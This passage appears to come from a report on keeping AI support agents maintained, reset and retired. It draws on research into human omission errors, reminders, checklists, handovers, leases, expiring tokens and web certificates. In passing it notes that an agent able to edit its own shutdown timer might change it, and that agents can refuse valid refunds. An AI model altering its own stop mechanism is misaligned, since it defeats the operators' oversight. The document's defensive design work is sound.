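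When something goes wrong, managers may blame the last person to touch the equipment. An Eastern Airlines jet lost power in all three engines in 1983 after mechanics fitted oil-system parts without their seals. The airline had already had 12 incidents with the same parts in 20 months. Each time, management blamed the mechanics rather than the procedure and disciplined or retrained individuals. The retailer would make a similar mistake if it reprimanded its engineer for the missed reset in September without asking whether the Monday routine gave her any cue.

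### Postponing upkeep on purpose

People also skip periodic work because they have decided to do it later. In July 2006 the Palmdale center lost power again when a traffic accident cut the main supply and the backup failed. Technicians told the Los Angeles Times (*Outages Highlight Internal FAA Rift*, 2006) that they had postponed maintenance on the backup equipment because dismantling it required two specialists and only one was on duty. An FAA vice president replied in the same article that detailed maintenance logs showed no postponement.

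Both accounts could be true if the technicians never recorded the delay. The postponement may have had nothing to do with the outage, which the FAA attributed to a faulty circuit board. Still, the technicians had no log entry to support their account, and managers who relied on the logs would not have known about the need for a second specialist.

Those technicians remembered the job but needed a second specialist. Postponing maintenance is also sometimes the right decision, because the work carries its own risks. Hobbs notes that power station outages become more frequent shortly after maintenance, and the Eastern jet was missing seals because of a routine preventive check.

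A delay is reasonable only if it stays within a known limit. A Palmdale technician could safely have moved a reset from day 30 to day 35 if he knew the radios would run until day 49. The crew at Dhahran couldn't judge a delay because nobody had told them about the 20-hour limit. A delay also has to gain something. Waiting for a second specialist makes the work safer, but waiting because Monday is busy gains little if Tuesday is just as busy.

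Someone who postpones a task may forget it. Suppose the retailer's engineer finds the agent halfway through a batch of refunds at nine. If she reset it immediately, she would have to spend half an hour checking which refunds had gone through. Waiting until eleven would avoid that, but if she forgot, the agent would run for another week and the resulting errors would take five hours to correct. With these invented figures, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance that she forgets is below 10%, since a tenth of five hours is half an hour. An alarm set for eleven might well keep the chance that low, but perhaps not a mental note to do it "once the refunds are finished".

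Repeated postponement is harder to justify. If the agent is processing refunds every Monday at nine, the engineer has a reason to postpone the reset every week, and it may never happen. The retailer should move the reset to a quieter hour. If no hour is quiet enough, the retailer has to decide openly whether to accept the interruption or drop the rule.

Airlines have less freedom to make such decisions alone. The 2015 directive on the 787 let them use a different method only with the FAA's approval, and it ruled out the special permits that can let an airplane fly before required work is done. A support agent hardly needs that much control. The retailer could let the engineer on duty postpone a reset once, to a stated time within the next day, and require a colleague's agreement for anything longer. She would record the new time and the reason when she postponed the reset.

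## Reminders, checklists and shared routines

An engineer who postpones the Monday reset until eleven has to remember it at eleven, and writing the new time in a log won't remind her. She could set a reminder, make a more specific plan, work from a checklist or have a colleague check. Some of these remedies support more stages of remembering and doing a task than others. A reminder mostly helps someone recall the task at the right moment, while a routine shared by two people can cover everything from forming the intention to checking the result. No published trial appears to have tested any of them on the upkeep of AI agents, so the evidence comes from laboratories, simulators and hospitals.

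### Reminders

For his 2002 article on omissions, Reason had 147 undergraduates list their ways of remembering necessary tasks. According to Albert, the most common were sticky notes, diary entries and lists. Ten academic psychologists then judged how well such methods met five criteria for a good reminder. Reason's criteria are:

- Conspicuous: the person notices it at the critical time.
- Contiguous: it is close to the task in time and place.
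- Context: it tells the person when and where to act.
- Content: it tells the person what to do.
- Check: it lets the person see which steps are done.

The popular methods do badly on this list for a weekly reset. The scores below are a rough judgement, and the retailer would have to build the message in the last row.

| Reminder for the Monday reset | Conspicuous | Contiguous | Context | Content | Check |
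|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticky note reading "reset agent" | No, after a few weeks | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Diary entry without an alert | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Phone alarm at nine with no text | Yes | In time only | Yes | No | No |
| Message at nine with a link to the agent's controls, which closes once a new session starts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nowinski and colleagues set only two requirements for a reminder, that people associate it with the specific intention and that they are likely to notice it when the action is due.

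Shayne Loft, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, tested the second requirement in air traffic control simulations. As in the simulation by Wilson and colleagues, participants had to remember to replace a routine action with a different one, here when they accepted certain aircraft into their sector. In *Designing memory aids to facilitate intentions to deviate from routine*, Loft, Smith and Bhaskara (2009) compared two ways of displaying this instruction. Constantly displaying it did not reduce forgetting compared with having no aid, but a pulsating instruction helped.

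Two further experiments, reported in *Prospective memory in an air traffic control simulation* (Loft, Smith and Bhaskara, 2011), confirmed the difference. Participants saw a display with the details of each special aircraft and the action it required. When the display flashed at the moment the aircraft needed accepting, participants made fewer memory errors, and the extra task interfered less with their other work. Displays that didn't signal that moment were no better than no display.

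*Memory Research Offers Clues to Preventing Human Error*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that people in the air traffic studies still forgot about 20% of the time with static aids such as notes, and far less with flashing aids. It calls the static aids somewhat helpful, but the results of the 2009 and 2011 experiments were less favorable.

Other evidence on static signs is more favourable. Finstad (2006) cites an experiment by McDaniel and others in which a small blue dot in the corner of a computer screen overcame the effect of interruptions. *Prospective memory in the ICU* reports that visual cues made nurses in a simulated intensive care unit more likely to carry out tasks that were due later. Perhaps a sign works while it is still new and the screen is fairly empty. A dot that had been in the corner of the retailer's screen since April would probably be as easy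 to ignore as the clock.

Even well-timed aids don't eliminate forgetting. In *Reducing prospective memory error and costs in simulated air traffic control* (2016), practice alone did not reduce errors, and some errors remained after people had practised with an aid. A second experiment kept the aids, but its instructions no longer presented the task as something to remember. Accuracy was high and the participants' other work did not suffer. People may do best when they trust the aid completely and stop trying to remember, which is reasonable only if the aid is reliable.

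Someone also has to set the reminder, and an engineer who feels sure she will remember may not do so. *Strategic reminder setting for time-based intentions* reports that people missed fewer actions due 10, 20 or 30 seconds later when they could set reminders, and that they used reminders more often for the longer delays. This is encouraging for a weekly task, though a week is far longer than any delay tested.

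A reminder can also appear on time and still not lead to a reset, if the engineer closes it at nine to let a batch of refunds finish. *Overview of systematic reviews of the effectiveness of reminders* reports that reminders to doctors and other clinicians generally improve their practice, and that reminder systems are more likely to work if they require a response or prompt people without having to be consulted. These findings suggest a partial remedy: the retailer's message could offer only two choices, to reset now or to enter a time for the message to return.

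Aircraft alarms go further by sounding only when a step has been missed. Fuzier, Izard and colleagues (2023), in *Safety in Healthcare*, describe an alarm that sounds, with a red message, if pilots set full takeoff thrust with the flaps in the wrong position. An alert that appears only when the agent's session is more than seven days old would work the same way. Unlike a reminder at a fixed time, it would also correct an engineer who wrongly remembered doing the reset.

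### Alert and approval fatigue

Each extra reminder makes the others less noticeable. Loft warns that reminders can become distractions if they are too frequent or badly timed. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason writes that false alarms reduce people's trust in a warning system. A weekly reminder that appears even when someone has already done the reset is a false alarm.

People who run agents already answer many permission prompts. When an agent asks too often, its user learns to click "allow" just to keep the work moving. *Back to the Future*, by two security specialists at NIST, the US standards agency, calls this consent fatigue and compares it to an attack in which criminals send someone repeated login requests until the person approves one without looking.

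Suppose the retailer had thirty agents and each sent ten approval requests a day. At ten seconds each, the 300 requests would take 50 minutes, and an engineer could halve that time by approving them without reading them. If the reset reminder arrived in the same list with the same kind of button, she might well dismiss it too. The retailer could put upkeep reminders somewhere else and have software confirm that a new session has started, instead of relying on a click. It could also cut the number of requests, for example with the "flight plans" NIST mentions, in which a person approves a set of planned actions together.

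People can also trust alerts so much that they stop checking for themselves. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment in which 120 participants wrote prescriptions on a computer. Some prescriptions contained a danger they should have caught.

| Computer support | Share of dangers missed |
|---|---|
| No alerts | 49.1% |
| Correct alert | 8.3% |
| Alerts in use, but none for this danger | 77.8% |

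An absent alert was therefore worse than no alert system at all, by almost 29 percentage points. Still, the alerts would help overall unless they failed very often. If a share *p* of dangers produces no alert, participants miss 8.3 × (1 − *p*) + 77.8 × *p* percent of them. That equals 49.1% when *p* is about 0.59, so the system would have to overlook almost six dangers in ten before people did better without it. (People would presumably trust such a poor system less, which would change the figures.)

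Spotting a bad prescription is a different task from remembering a reset, but an engineer who relies on a Monday reminder could still be worse off than one who never had it if the reminder stops without warning. That could easily happen if it is in the personal calendar of someone who changes teams. The retailer should send the reminder from a shared account to whoever is on duty, and somebody should check that it arrives.

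### If-then plans

Besides relying on outside reminders, people can create a cue by planning. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer distinguishes a goal intention, such as "I want to keep the agent's context fresh", from an implementation intention, which specifies when, where and how to act. The second usually takes an if-then form: "If the Monday handover meeting ends, then I will open the agent's controls and start the reset." Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that the plan forms a strong link in memory between a situation and a response. The situation then prompts the action, so the person doesn't have to keep the goal in mind.

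Such a plan helps at the first stage by making a vague intention specific, and at the third by making people more likely to remember it at the right moment. Most of the forgotten intentions in Holbrook and Dismukes's diary study lacked this kind of detail.

In 2006, Gollwitzer and Sheeran pooled 94 tests of if-then plans, with more than 8,000 participants. *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* reports an average effect of *d* = 0.65, where *d* is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person with an if-then plan would do better than one without about 68% of the time, compared with 50% if the plans had no effect.

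Later estimates are mostly lower. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) pooled 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome, sample and other study features. Effects were larger when plans had an if-then form, when people rehearsed them and when people were highly motivated.

Research on particular uses gives more reason for caution. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* cites three earlier meta-analyses on healthy eating, which estimated the effect at 0.51, then 0.33, then 0.26. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print successful studies, lowered the last estimate to 0.12. With an effect that small, a person with a plan would do better than a person without one only about 53% of the time. However, those analyses included looser kinds of planning as well as strict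 if-then plans.

Excluding some studies can also raise the estimate. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* reports an average effect of 0.31, which drops to 0.18 without small studies that had unusually large effects but rises to 0.52 without studies at high risk of bias.

If-then plans probably help, though by less than the 2006 figure suggests. Much of this research is about people who struggle to do something unwelcome, such as eating more vegetables, whereas an engineer who forgets a reset has a different problem. She may also get less from a plan than a highly motivated person would, because the reset matters more to the retailer than to her. But the plan takes a minute to make and needs no upkeep, so even a small benefit would justify it.

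An if-then plan fails when the "if" doesn't happen, for instance because someone cancels the meeting that was supposed to prompt the action. When the duty passes to a colleague, she has to form her own plan, and reading somebody else's may not create the same link in memory between the cue and the action.

### Checklists

A checklist helps mainly at the fourth and fifth stages, carrying out the steps and checking them. It lets a person keep her place, which is easy to lose. Memory Key's *Forgetting Intentions*, a digest of memory research, describes an experiment in which 300 people performed a fixed series of steps on a computer. Right after an interruption of about four seconds, they chose the wrong step 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% on later trials. After a phone call, an engineer who has ticked off each finished step can see where she left off.

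Memory Key also summarises the most direct test of whether checklists prevent omissions. Seventeen operating-room teams, including surgeons, anaesthesia staff and nurses, worked through 106 simulated emergencies. Each team had checklists for a random half of its scenarios and relied on memory for the others. Teams omitted 6% of critical steps with the checklists and 23% without them, and every team did better when it had the checklists.

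Retiring the retailer's agent takes five steps. If those rates applied to each step independently, an engineer working from memory would complete all five about 27% of the time (0.77⁵), and one with a checklist about 73% (0.94⁵). Both figures are probably too low, because retiring an agent is calmer than a surgical emergency, but they show how quickly small omission rates add up over several steps.

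Evidence from real operations is less consistent. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a study of the World Health Organization's checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. Staff used it before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient left the operating room. The researchers compared 3,733 patients treated before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards.

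Ontario later required its hospitals to report how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. They found no significant benefit.

| Setting | Outcome | Without checklist | With checklist |
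|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated emergencies | Critical steps omitted | 23% | 6% |
| Eight hospitals, 2009 | Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Eight hospitals, 2009 | Patients with complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario, 2014 | Deaths | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Ontario, 2014 | Complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Chance can't explain the difference between the two hospital studies. The 95% confidence interval for deaths in Ontario runs from a 20% reduction in the odds to a 3% increase, whereas deaths in the eight hospitals fell by nearly half. For complications, the Ontario interval rules out a reduction of more than about 10%, but the earlier study found a 36% reduction.

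The results probably differ partly because Ontario's hospitals had less to gain. Their patients were already at lower risk, and staff may already have been doing most of the steps on the checklist. The 2009 study also had no comparison group, so other improvements at the eight hospitals could have contributed to its result.

The way staff used the checklist may matter more. In the eight hospitals, local teams introduced it with lectures, written material or direct guidance. The share of patients who received all six of the safety measures researchers tracked rose from 34% to 57%. In Ontario, the hospitals themselves reported almost complete use, and the province didn't require any particular training. The surgeon Lucian Leape argued in an editorial on the Ontario study that the checklist had probably failed there because many teams were not really using it. That is plausible, but Urbach and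 colleagues had no observations from the operating rooms to confirm it.

The simulation does not address this question, because the teams had the lists in front of them and knew researchers were studying them. It also counted omitted steps, most of which would not kill a patient. A checklist could therefore reduce omissions considerably and still have little measurable effect on deaths.

Ticking boxes without doing the work is a known problem outside surgery too. *Implementation of checklists in health care; learning from high-reliability organisations* quotes one person who warns against "performing the checklist without being mentally present". If half the teams in the simulation had ignored their checklists, as Swain and Guttmann's nuclear handbook would suggest, the overall omission rate would have been about 14.5% instead of 6%.

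Conroy, Faught and colleagues (2023), in *Medical physics practice guideline 4.b*, advise hospital physicists to write down the actual value from a task, with the acceptable limits printed beside it, so that a wrong value stands out. They would limit checklists to critical steps that are often missed, because too many lists lead to "checklist fatigue", and would remove lists that people no longer need. They also warn that a completed list can create the illusion that everything is fine.

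On the retailer's retirement checklist, an engineer could easily tick a box labelled "order-system key revoked" from memory. If the item instead asked for the result of a test query with the old key, and gave "access refused" as the only acceptable answer, the engineer would have to try the key.

However, a checklist only helps someone who opens it. It suits retiring an agent, where an engineer starts the job but may leave out later steps. It helps less with the Monday reset because when it is missed, the usual reason is that nobody started it. A checklist would not have helped with the radios at Palmdale unless something had also prompted a technician to open it.

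### Checks by a second person

A colleague can notice that a whole job has not been done. Fuzier and colleagues describe how, when one pilot changes the heading, altitude or speed, the other must confirm it. At a French cancer institute, a nurse who programs a morphine pump asks a colleague to compare the settings with the prescription.

These checks mainly support the fifth stage. Swain and Guttmann estimated that someone checking routine work would overlook about 10% of errors with written materials and about 20% without them. They put the chance of missing a scheduled task at 1%, so if a check overlooked 10% of those omissions, one task in a thousand would be missed without being caught. For a weekly reset, that is about one uncaught omission every twenty years.

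That multiplication assumes that the check doesn't change the engineer's behaviour, but it may. She might take less care because a colleague will look, while the colleague expects to find the reset done because it always has been. If her omission rate rose to 5% and the colleague overlooked half of her omissions, together they would miss 2.5% of resets, more than she would have missed alone. These figures are invented, but according to Reason, one of the conditions that make inspectors miss a problem is not expecting one.

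Psychologists call a related effect diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less obliged to act when others could act instead. In Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), students heard what they believed was another student having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% reported it before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four others. A stale agent is much less alarming than a seizure, so if six engineers receive the same reset reminder, each can even more easily leave it to someone else.

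Common sense suggests that a reminder from a colleague is only as reliable as that colleague's memory. Memory Key describes a pilot study that is consistent with this, though its sample was tiny. In the study, 11 married couples played a board game full of tasks to remember. Middle-aged couples benefited more from working together than older ones, and couples who supported and encouraged each other did best.

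People who watch a colleague do a task can even remember doing it themselves. In other experiments that Memory Key reports, people performed some simple actions and watched videos of someone else performing others. Two weeks later, they often remembered doing actions they had only watched, even after a warning about the effect. An engineer who saw her colleague reset the agent last Monday might later remember resetting it herself.

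Some ways of organising the check reduce these problems. Conroy and colleagues advise that a check meant to catch errors works best without the person who did the original task, and that people may check more carefully if they know someone will audit their work. Pilots and controllers use read-back, in which the listener repeats the instruction instead of answering "yes" or "ok", so that the speaker can hear whether it was understood.

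Read-back would be particularly useful when the retailer's engineers hand over work. The engineer who moved teams on a Friday could have told her successor, "Revoke the order-system key on Monday, after the accounts export finishes." Repeating the action and its timing would at least have given the successor a definite intention to start with. Some evidence suggests that structured handovers help. Fuzier and colleagues cite a study in which a handover checklist for patients leaving surgery was associated with fewer episodes of low blood oxygen, but this doesn't show that the checklist was the cause.

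### A reset at the Monday handover

A routine tied to a regular event can combine these remedies. If one of the retailer's duty engineers hands over to the next every Monday at nine, they can reset the agent then. Both are present and have stopped other work, and the handover happens whether or not anyone is thinking about the agent. If a holiday moves the handover to Tuesday, the reset moves with it.

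The routine could go as follows:

1. **One name.** The rota names the incoming engineer as the person responsible for the reset. The outgoing engineer checks it, and nobody else receives the reminder.
2. **The agent's age.** The shared screen for the meeting shows "Support agent: current session 7 days old" in large type. The number turns red on the eighth day and stays on the team's dashboard all week.
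3. **A look at the work.** The incoming engineer compares twenty recent refunds with the order records and reads any notes the agent has added to its memory files since the last handover. She also asks whether the company still needs the agent.
4. **The reset.** She has the agent write its handoff note, reads it for unfinished refunds, ends the session and starts a new one. If a batch is running, she may postpone the reset once, by up to a day, and sets an alarm before the meeting ends.
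5. **The result.** She writes down the new session's start time, the number of wrong refunds out of twenty and her name, or else the reason for the delay and the new time. The outgoing engineer reads the start time from the screen and compares it with the entry.

Because of the rota, a particular person intends to do the reset, and the meeting prompts her to do it. The written start time makes a false memory or an automatic tick easier to catch, because last Monday's date would be obviously wrong. The outgoing engineer also has to read the time from the screen rather than just agree that the reset took place. Fuzier and colleagues describe another practice that the retailer could use to protect the few minutes this takes. In some hospitals, staff doing delicate work wear a conspicuous "do not interrupt" badge, and an engineer could use her phone settings and chat status in the same way.

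All of this depends on the meeting taking place. The merger that ended the retailer's old rota in August would also have ended any ritual attached to it. Showing the session's age on the dashboard offers some protection, since anyone who opened it on 15 September would have seen that the session was eight days old. But diffusion of responsibility applies here too, so a red number that six people can see may stay red for weeks. The person who reorganises the teams needs to have the ritual on her list of things to reassign.

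The routine also becomes impractical with many agents. Checking twenty refunds at half a minute each takes ten minutes a week for one agent, or a little over eight hours a year. For thirty agents, it would take five hours every Monday. Engineers would start ticking items off without reading them, so the retailer would do better to look closely at a few agents each week, chosen by risk or at random, and let software handle routine resets for the others.

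A timer can't replace looking at the agent's work, though it could end the session at nine every Monday more reliably than any engineer. It would clear the session whether the agent was working well or refusing valid refunds, and it would reload a false note from the memory files each time. It also wouldn't reveal that the agent's job had ended in June.

Twenty refunds are a small sample, though. If the agent gets 5% of refunds wrong, the chance of at least one error in the sample is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If it gets 1% wrong, the chance is 18%. Faults in the memory files survive each reset, so the engineers have several Mondays to find them. After four handovers and 80 refunds, the chance of having seen at least one error is about 98% at the 5% error rate and 55% at the 1% rate.

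Those odds assume that the engineer compares each refund with the order, and she may stop doing so after several Mondays with no errors. The retailer could test this by occasionally adding a fake incorrect refund to the list she reviews, without paying it out, after telling the engineers that it will run such tests. If she records no errors that week, the handover is no longer working as a check.

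## Timers, expiring credentials and other automatic stops

The Monday handover works only if two engineers turn up and do it, but software can end a session, reject a key or stop an agent at a set time whether or not anyone remembers. Some of these mechanisms require an engineer to renew the agent's permission to run. If she forgets, the agent stops instead of continuing to run, and somebody soon complains.

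### Four mechanisms

A scheduled restart ends a session at a fixed time and starts another, as OpenClaw does at four in the morning. A short-lived credential includes an expiry time, after which other systems refuse it. A lease is permission to run or to use a system, and it ends at a set time unless someone renews it. A watchdog timer waits for a regular signal and acts if the signal doesn't arrive.

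| Mechanism | Input | Trigger | Action | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled restart | The clock | The set time arrives | Save a handoff note, end the session, start a new one | The scheduler breaks and the old session carries on |
| Short-lived credential | The expiry time in the credential | The agent uses it after that time | The receiving system refuses the request | Software fetches a new credential for an agent nobody needs |
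| Lease | An end date and any renewal | The end date passes without a renewal | Warn, wait, then stop the agent | The owner misses the warning and a useful agent stops |
| Watchdog timer | A regular signal | The signal is late | Restart or stop the agent | A stuck agent keeps sending the signal |

When these mechanisms break, some leave the agent running and others stop it from working. Suppose the retailer's restarts depend on a small server that someone switches off during a clear-out. The agent's session then keeps getting older, as if an engineer had forgotten the reset, and nothing looks wrong. If the software that renews the agent's credentials breaks, the agent's queries fail within hours and customers stop getting replies. That is worse for customers in the short run, but somebody will fix it.

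A watchdog needs a signal that shows the agent is doing its work. The retailer's agent could send a message every minute, and the watchdog would end the session if five minutes passed without one. This would catch a crash or a freeze, but it would miss agents like those on the simulated island that answered prompts with full stops, because the software around an idle model can keep sending the message. The retailer could count answered emails instead, but then the watchdog would end a working session on a quiet night.

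Many watchdogs also restart whatever has stopped, which keeps an unwanted agent running. A watchdog can catch an agent that nobody is looking after only if it checks for a signal from a person. Trains have long had such a device, which applies the brakes if the driver lets go of a handle or pedal. The retailer's watchdog might stop the agent when no engineer has opened the agent's controls for two weeks.

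### A lease with a warning and a grace period

A lease requires a deliberate renewal. Suppose the retailer grants its agent a 28-day lease on Tuesday 1 September, choosing 28 days so that the lease always ends on the same weekday. A program on a separate server then runs the following checks.

```
LEASE = 28 days     WARNING = 7 days     GRACE = 2 days

every hour:
    if now < lease_end - WARNING:
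        do nothing

    else if owner has renewed since the first warning:
        lease_end = lease_end + LEASE
        let the agent take new work

    else if now < lease_end:
        warn owner and deputy, once a day

    else if now < lease_end + GRACE:
        send new work to staff
        let the agent finish open tasks
        save handoff note

    else:
        save handoff note, if possible
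        end session and block new ones
        revoke credentials
        tell owner and deputy what has stopped
```

If nobody renews, the owner and her deputy receive a message every day from 22 September. On 29 September, new email starts going to staff while the agent finishes the refunds it has begun. On Thursday 1 October, the program ends the session and revokes the keys.

The grace period protects unfinished work and gives people a better cue than the warnings did. Support staff who suddenly have to answer the agent's email will ask why while there are still two days left to renew. The program requires a handoff note only "if possible", because otherwise an agent that couldn't write one would never stop. It runs on a separate server from the agent, because an agent that can edit its own timer might change it, even by accident while tidying files.

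A 30-day lease would have stopped the agent after the August merger, because it would have run out even with nobody on the rota. An owner can renew the lease at most seven days early, so the agent can't run for more than 37 days after its last renewal.

Some developers want to apply the idea to individual permissions. In a comment to NIST, the company Project Navi proposes granting permissions to a software-development agent as leases. Its proposed design also treats the agent as untrusted and separates it from the more privileged programs around it.

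### How an agent's tokens expire

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an online service. NIST's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025), a draft guide for cloud services and the agencies that use them, explains how OAuth tokens work. An authorization server checks who is asking and issues an access token for a particular service. The program may also get a refresh token, which it exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires.

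Suppose the retailer's agent gets an access token for the order system at 9:00, valid until 10:00. The order system checks the token's signature and expiry time on each query without contacting the authorization server. This works well for large numbers of requests, but the check doesn't reflect any changes made since 9:00. If the engineer disables the agent's account at 9:20, the authorization server won't issue another token, but the current one may keep working for another 40 minutes. Alternatively, every service can check with a central server, which can withdraw access at once but has historically been harder to run at scale.

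Token expiry makes up for slow revocation. IDPro, an association for digital identity professionals, recommends real-time revocation and advises organizations that lack it to think carefully about how long their tokens last.

However, a one-hour access token doesn't limit how long a forgotten agent keeps its access. Every hour, the agent's software exchanges the refresh token for a new access token, for as long as the authorization server allows. An agent that runs unnoticed for six months would get about 4,400 access tokens. The refresh token needs its own end date, or the account behind it needs a lease.

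Workload identities come closer to solving the problem of retired agents. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes SPIFFE, a framework that gives running programs cryptographic identities, and SPIRE, software that implements it. SPIRE checks facts about a program, such as which machine it runs on, then issues it a short-lived identity and replaces that identity before it expires. When the program ends, nothing requests a replacement, and the last identity soon expires.

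For the retailer, stopping the agent would then also end its access, so the engineer would have no separate step to forget. This works only with systems that accept such identities. If a courier's tracking service takes a permanent key, someone would still have to revoke that key. An agent the engineer left enabled would also get a new identity the next time something started it.

### NIST's work on agent credentials

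In the concept paper, Booth and colleagues take no position on long-lived credentials. They ask readers how organizations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or last only for the length of a task. They also list a standard called SCIM as a possible way to create and remove agents' identities across many systems. With it, the retailer's engineer might not have to remember every administration page when she retires an agent.

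NIST specialists wrote in a blog post on 27 August 2026 that a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get an agent working, but that anyone who obtains the key can use it. They noted that people also leave such keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs, and that companies commonly run short-lived agents without realizing that the credentials should be short-lived too. They recommended narrowly limited tokens and existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE.

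On 15 September, NIST and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published the final version of their guide to tokens. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* that, under the guide, access and identity tokens should last no more than an hour and systems must reject expired ones. Organizations should replace the keys that sign tokens at least every 90 days on high-impact systems and at least once a year elsewhere. The guide covers tokens that agents use, but it is voluntary and leaves the wider risks of agents' access to later guidelines. A company could follow the one-hour limit and still have an agent that nobody remembers, because the guide limits how long each token lasts but not how many times it can be renewed.

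The project announced in the concept paper is still at an early stage. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference session description, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST added a second post in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is the page's term for AI), lists its status as "Soliciting Comments". The center has released a summary of the responses and an online hub, and will take feedback continuously. It has not yet published a project description, which would come before the practice guide it plans as the main result.

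### Web certificates

Websites use expiring credentials on a much larger scale. A web certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the real site, and browsers reject expired ones. Certificate issuers and browser makers agree on the maximum lifetime through a voluntary body, the CA/Browser Forum. In April 2025 they voted to cut it from 398 days to 47. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 issuers in favor, none against and five abstaining, and all four browser makers (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) in favor.

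Helme sets out the steps in *shorter certificates are coming*. The last column below shows the minimum average number of replacements a site needs per year.

| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | Replacements a year |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 0.9 |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 1.8 |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 3.7 |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 7.8 |

The 200-day limit is already in force. DigiCert, which issues certificates, began applying its own limit on 24 February 2026 to prepare for it, according to the company's *Shortened TLS/SSL Certificate Validity*.

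One reason for the change is that a certificate can become wrong after it is issued, for example when the domain changes owner. If the domain changes owner at a random point in the certificate's life, the old owner still has a valid certificate for another 199 days on average under the 398-day limit, and about 24 days under the 47-day limit. Shorter lifetimes also limit the harm from an issuer's mistakes and make it easier to replace weak cryptography quickly.

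Another reason is that revocation often fails. It protects people only if several parties act, and the CA/Browser Forum reports that it doesn't consistently happen on time, even when the rules set a deadline. Status checks can also slow a page down or get no answer. By contrast, the forum calls validity periods and their enforcement "incredibly reliable". The same argument applies to an agent's keys, since an engineer has to remember to revoke a key, but a system can reject an expired one just by checking its date.

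Shorter certificate lifetimes mean more renewals, and so more chances to forget one. Swain and Guttmann estimated that people miss 1% of infrequent scheduled tasks. At that rate, a company that replaces 100 certificates by hand would miss about one replacement a year under the old limit and almost eight under the new one, though the rate might fall as the job became more familiar. UW–Madison's *SSL/TLS Certificate* advises university staff who renew by hand to switch to ACME, a protocol that lets software request and renew certificates. The forum lists more automation as a side benefit of the change.

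Automatic renewal is safer for certificates than for agents because an issuer has to confirm that the applicant controls the domain. Issuers can now reuse an old confirmation for months, but by 2029 the limit will be ten days. A company that has sold a domain therefore can't keep renewing the certificate for long. An agent's software can usually renew its access just by showing that it still holds the right credential, even if the company no longer needs the agent.

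### Outages from certificates

People notice an expired certificate at once. On 15 November 2026, certificates expired for a service run by ngrok, which connects private systems to the internet. According to outages.live's *ngrok* (2026), traffic through the service would stay blocked until ngrok added new certificates.

On 31 August, Outlook stopped connecting to Microsoft 365 for customers of an IT specialist. Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026) attributes this to a forgotten renewal and notes that Microsoft had confirmed at least one outage. But it infers the expiry from error messages, which can't show whether a person forgot to renew or renewal software failed.

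People can also renew a certificate and still have an outage, because many web servers read certificates only when they start or reload. 12happy's *Certificate renewed but still expired?* (2026) discusses reports on 30 November that British Airways had lost its in-flight Wi-Fi because of an expired certificate. One person who checked the address from the ground found a certificate issued on 25 October and suspected that nobody had reloaded the server afterwards. This fault is common, but the cause of the outage remains unconfirmed. 12happy advises checking the certificate that visitors receive instead of trusting the renewal log.

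Replacing certificates can also cause trouble. On 22 October, the messaging service PubNub reported that an error in updating its certificates might be causing connection problems for some clients (Pingoru, *Certificate Issue Causing Potential Connection Issues*, 2026). On 11 November, Cloudflare advised customers to pause redeployments of certificates while it investigated a fault (*SSL Certificate Provisioning Issue*, 2026). Certificates already in use kept working, so customers could wait unless theirs were about to expire. A company that replaces a 47-day certificate on day 30 has 17 days to deal with such problems.

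The retailer should expect the same trade from leases. It would have fewer agents running unnoticed and more interruptions to agents it wants.

### Interrupted work and unwanted renewals

An automatic stop can do more harm than the fault it guards against. This may have happened in Palmdale, if the radio system shut itself down by design. The retailer faces a smaller risk. If the agent restarts after paying a refund but before recording the payment, it could pay the refund again. A grace period makes this less likely. Giving each refund a unique number that the payment system accepts only once would prevent a second payment even after a crash.

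The lease stops new work before the final deadline because a busy agent may never become idle on its own. OpenClaw's "incognito" threads don't have this earlier cutoff.

Automatic renewal causes the opposite problem. Suppose the retailer's software renews the lease of any agent that has run in the past 60 days. This rule would stop idle agents like those Arrakis found. But customers' emails would keep starting the support agent, so the software would always renew its lease, even if staff had taken over its work and were ignoring its replies.

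Having a person renew each lease avoids this but adds to consent fatigue, since thirty agents on 28-day leases need about 390 renewals a year. The retailer could give longer leases to agents that can only read data and shorter ones to those that can spend money. It could also replace the "renew" button with a question that requires some knowledge of the agent, such as who used its work last month. If the owner can't answer, the agent can probably be retired.

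### Copied keys

If someone has copied the agent's key, for example into a test script, the copy will still work after the agent's lease ends. The final step of the lease has to revoke the key at the order system, because deleting it from the agent's files would not disable the copy.

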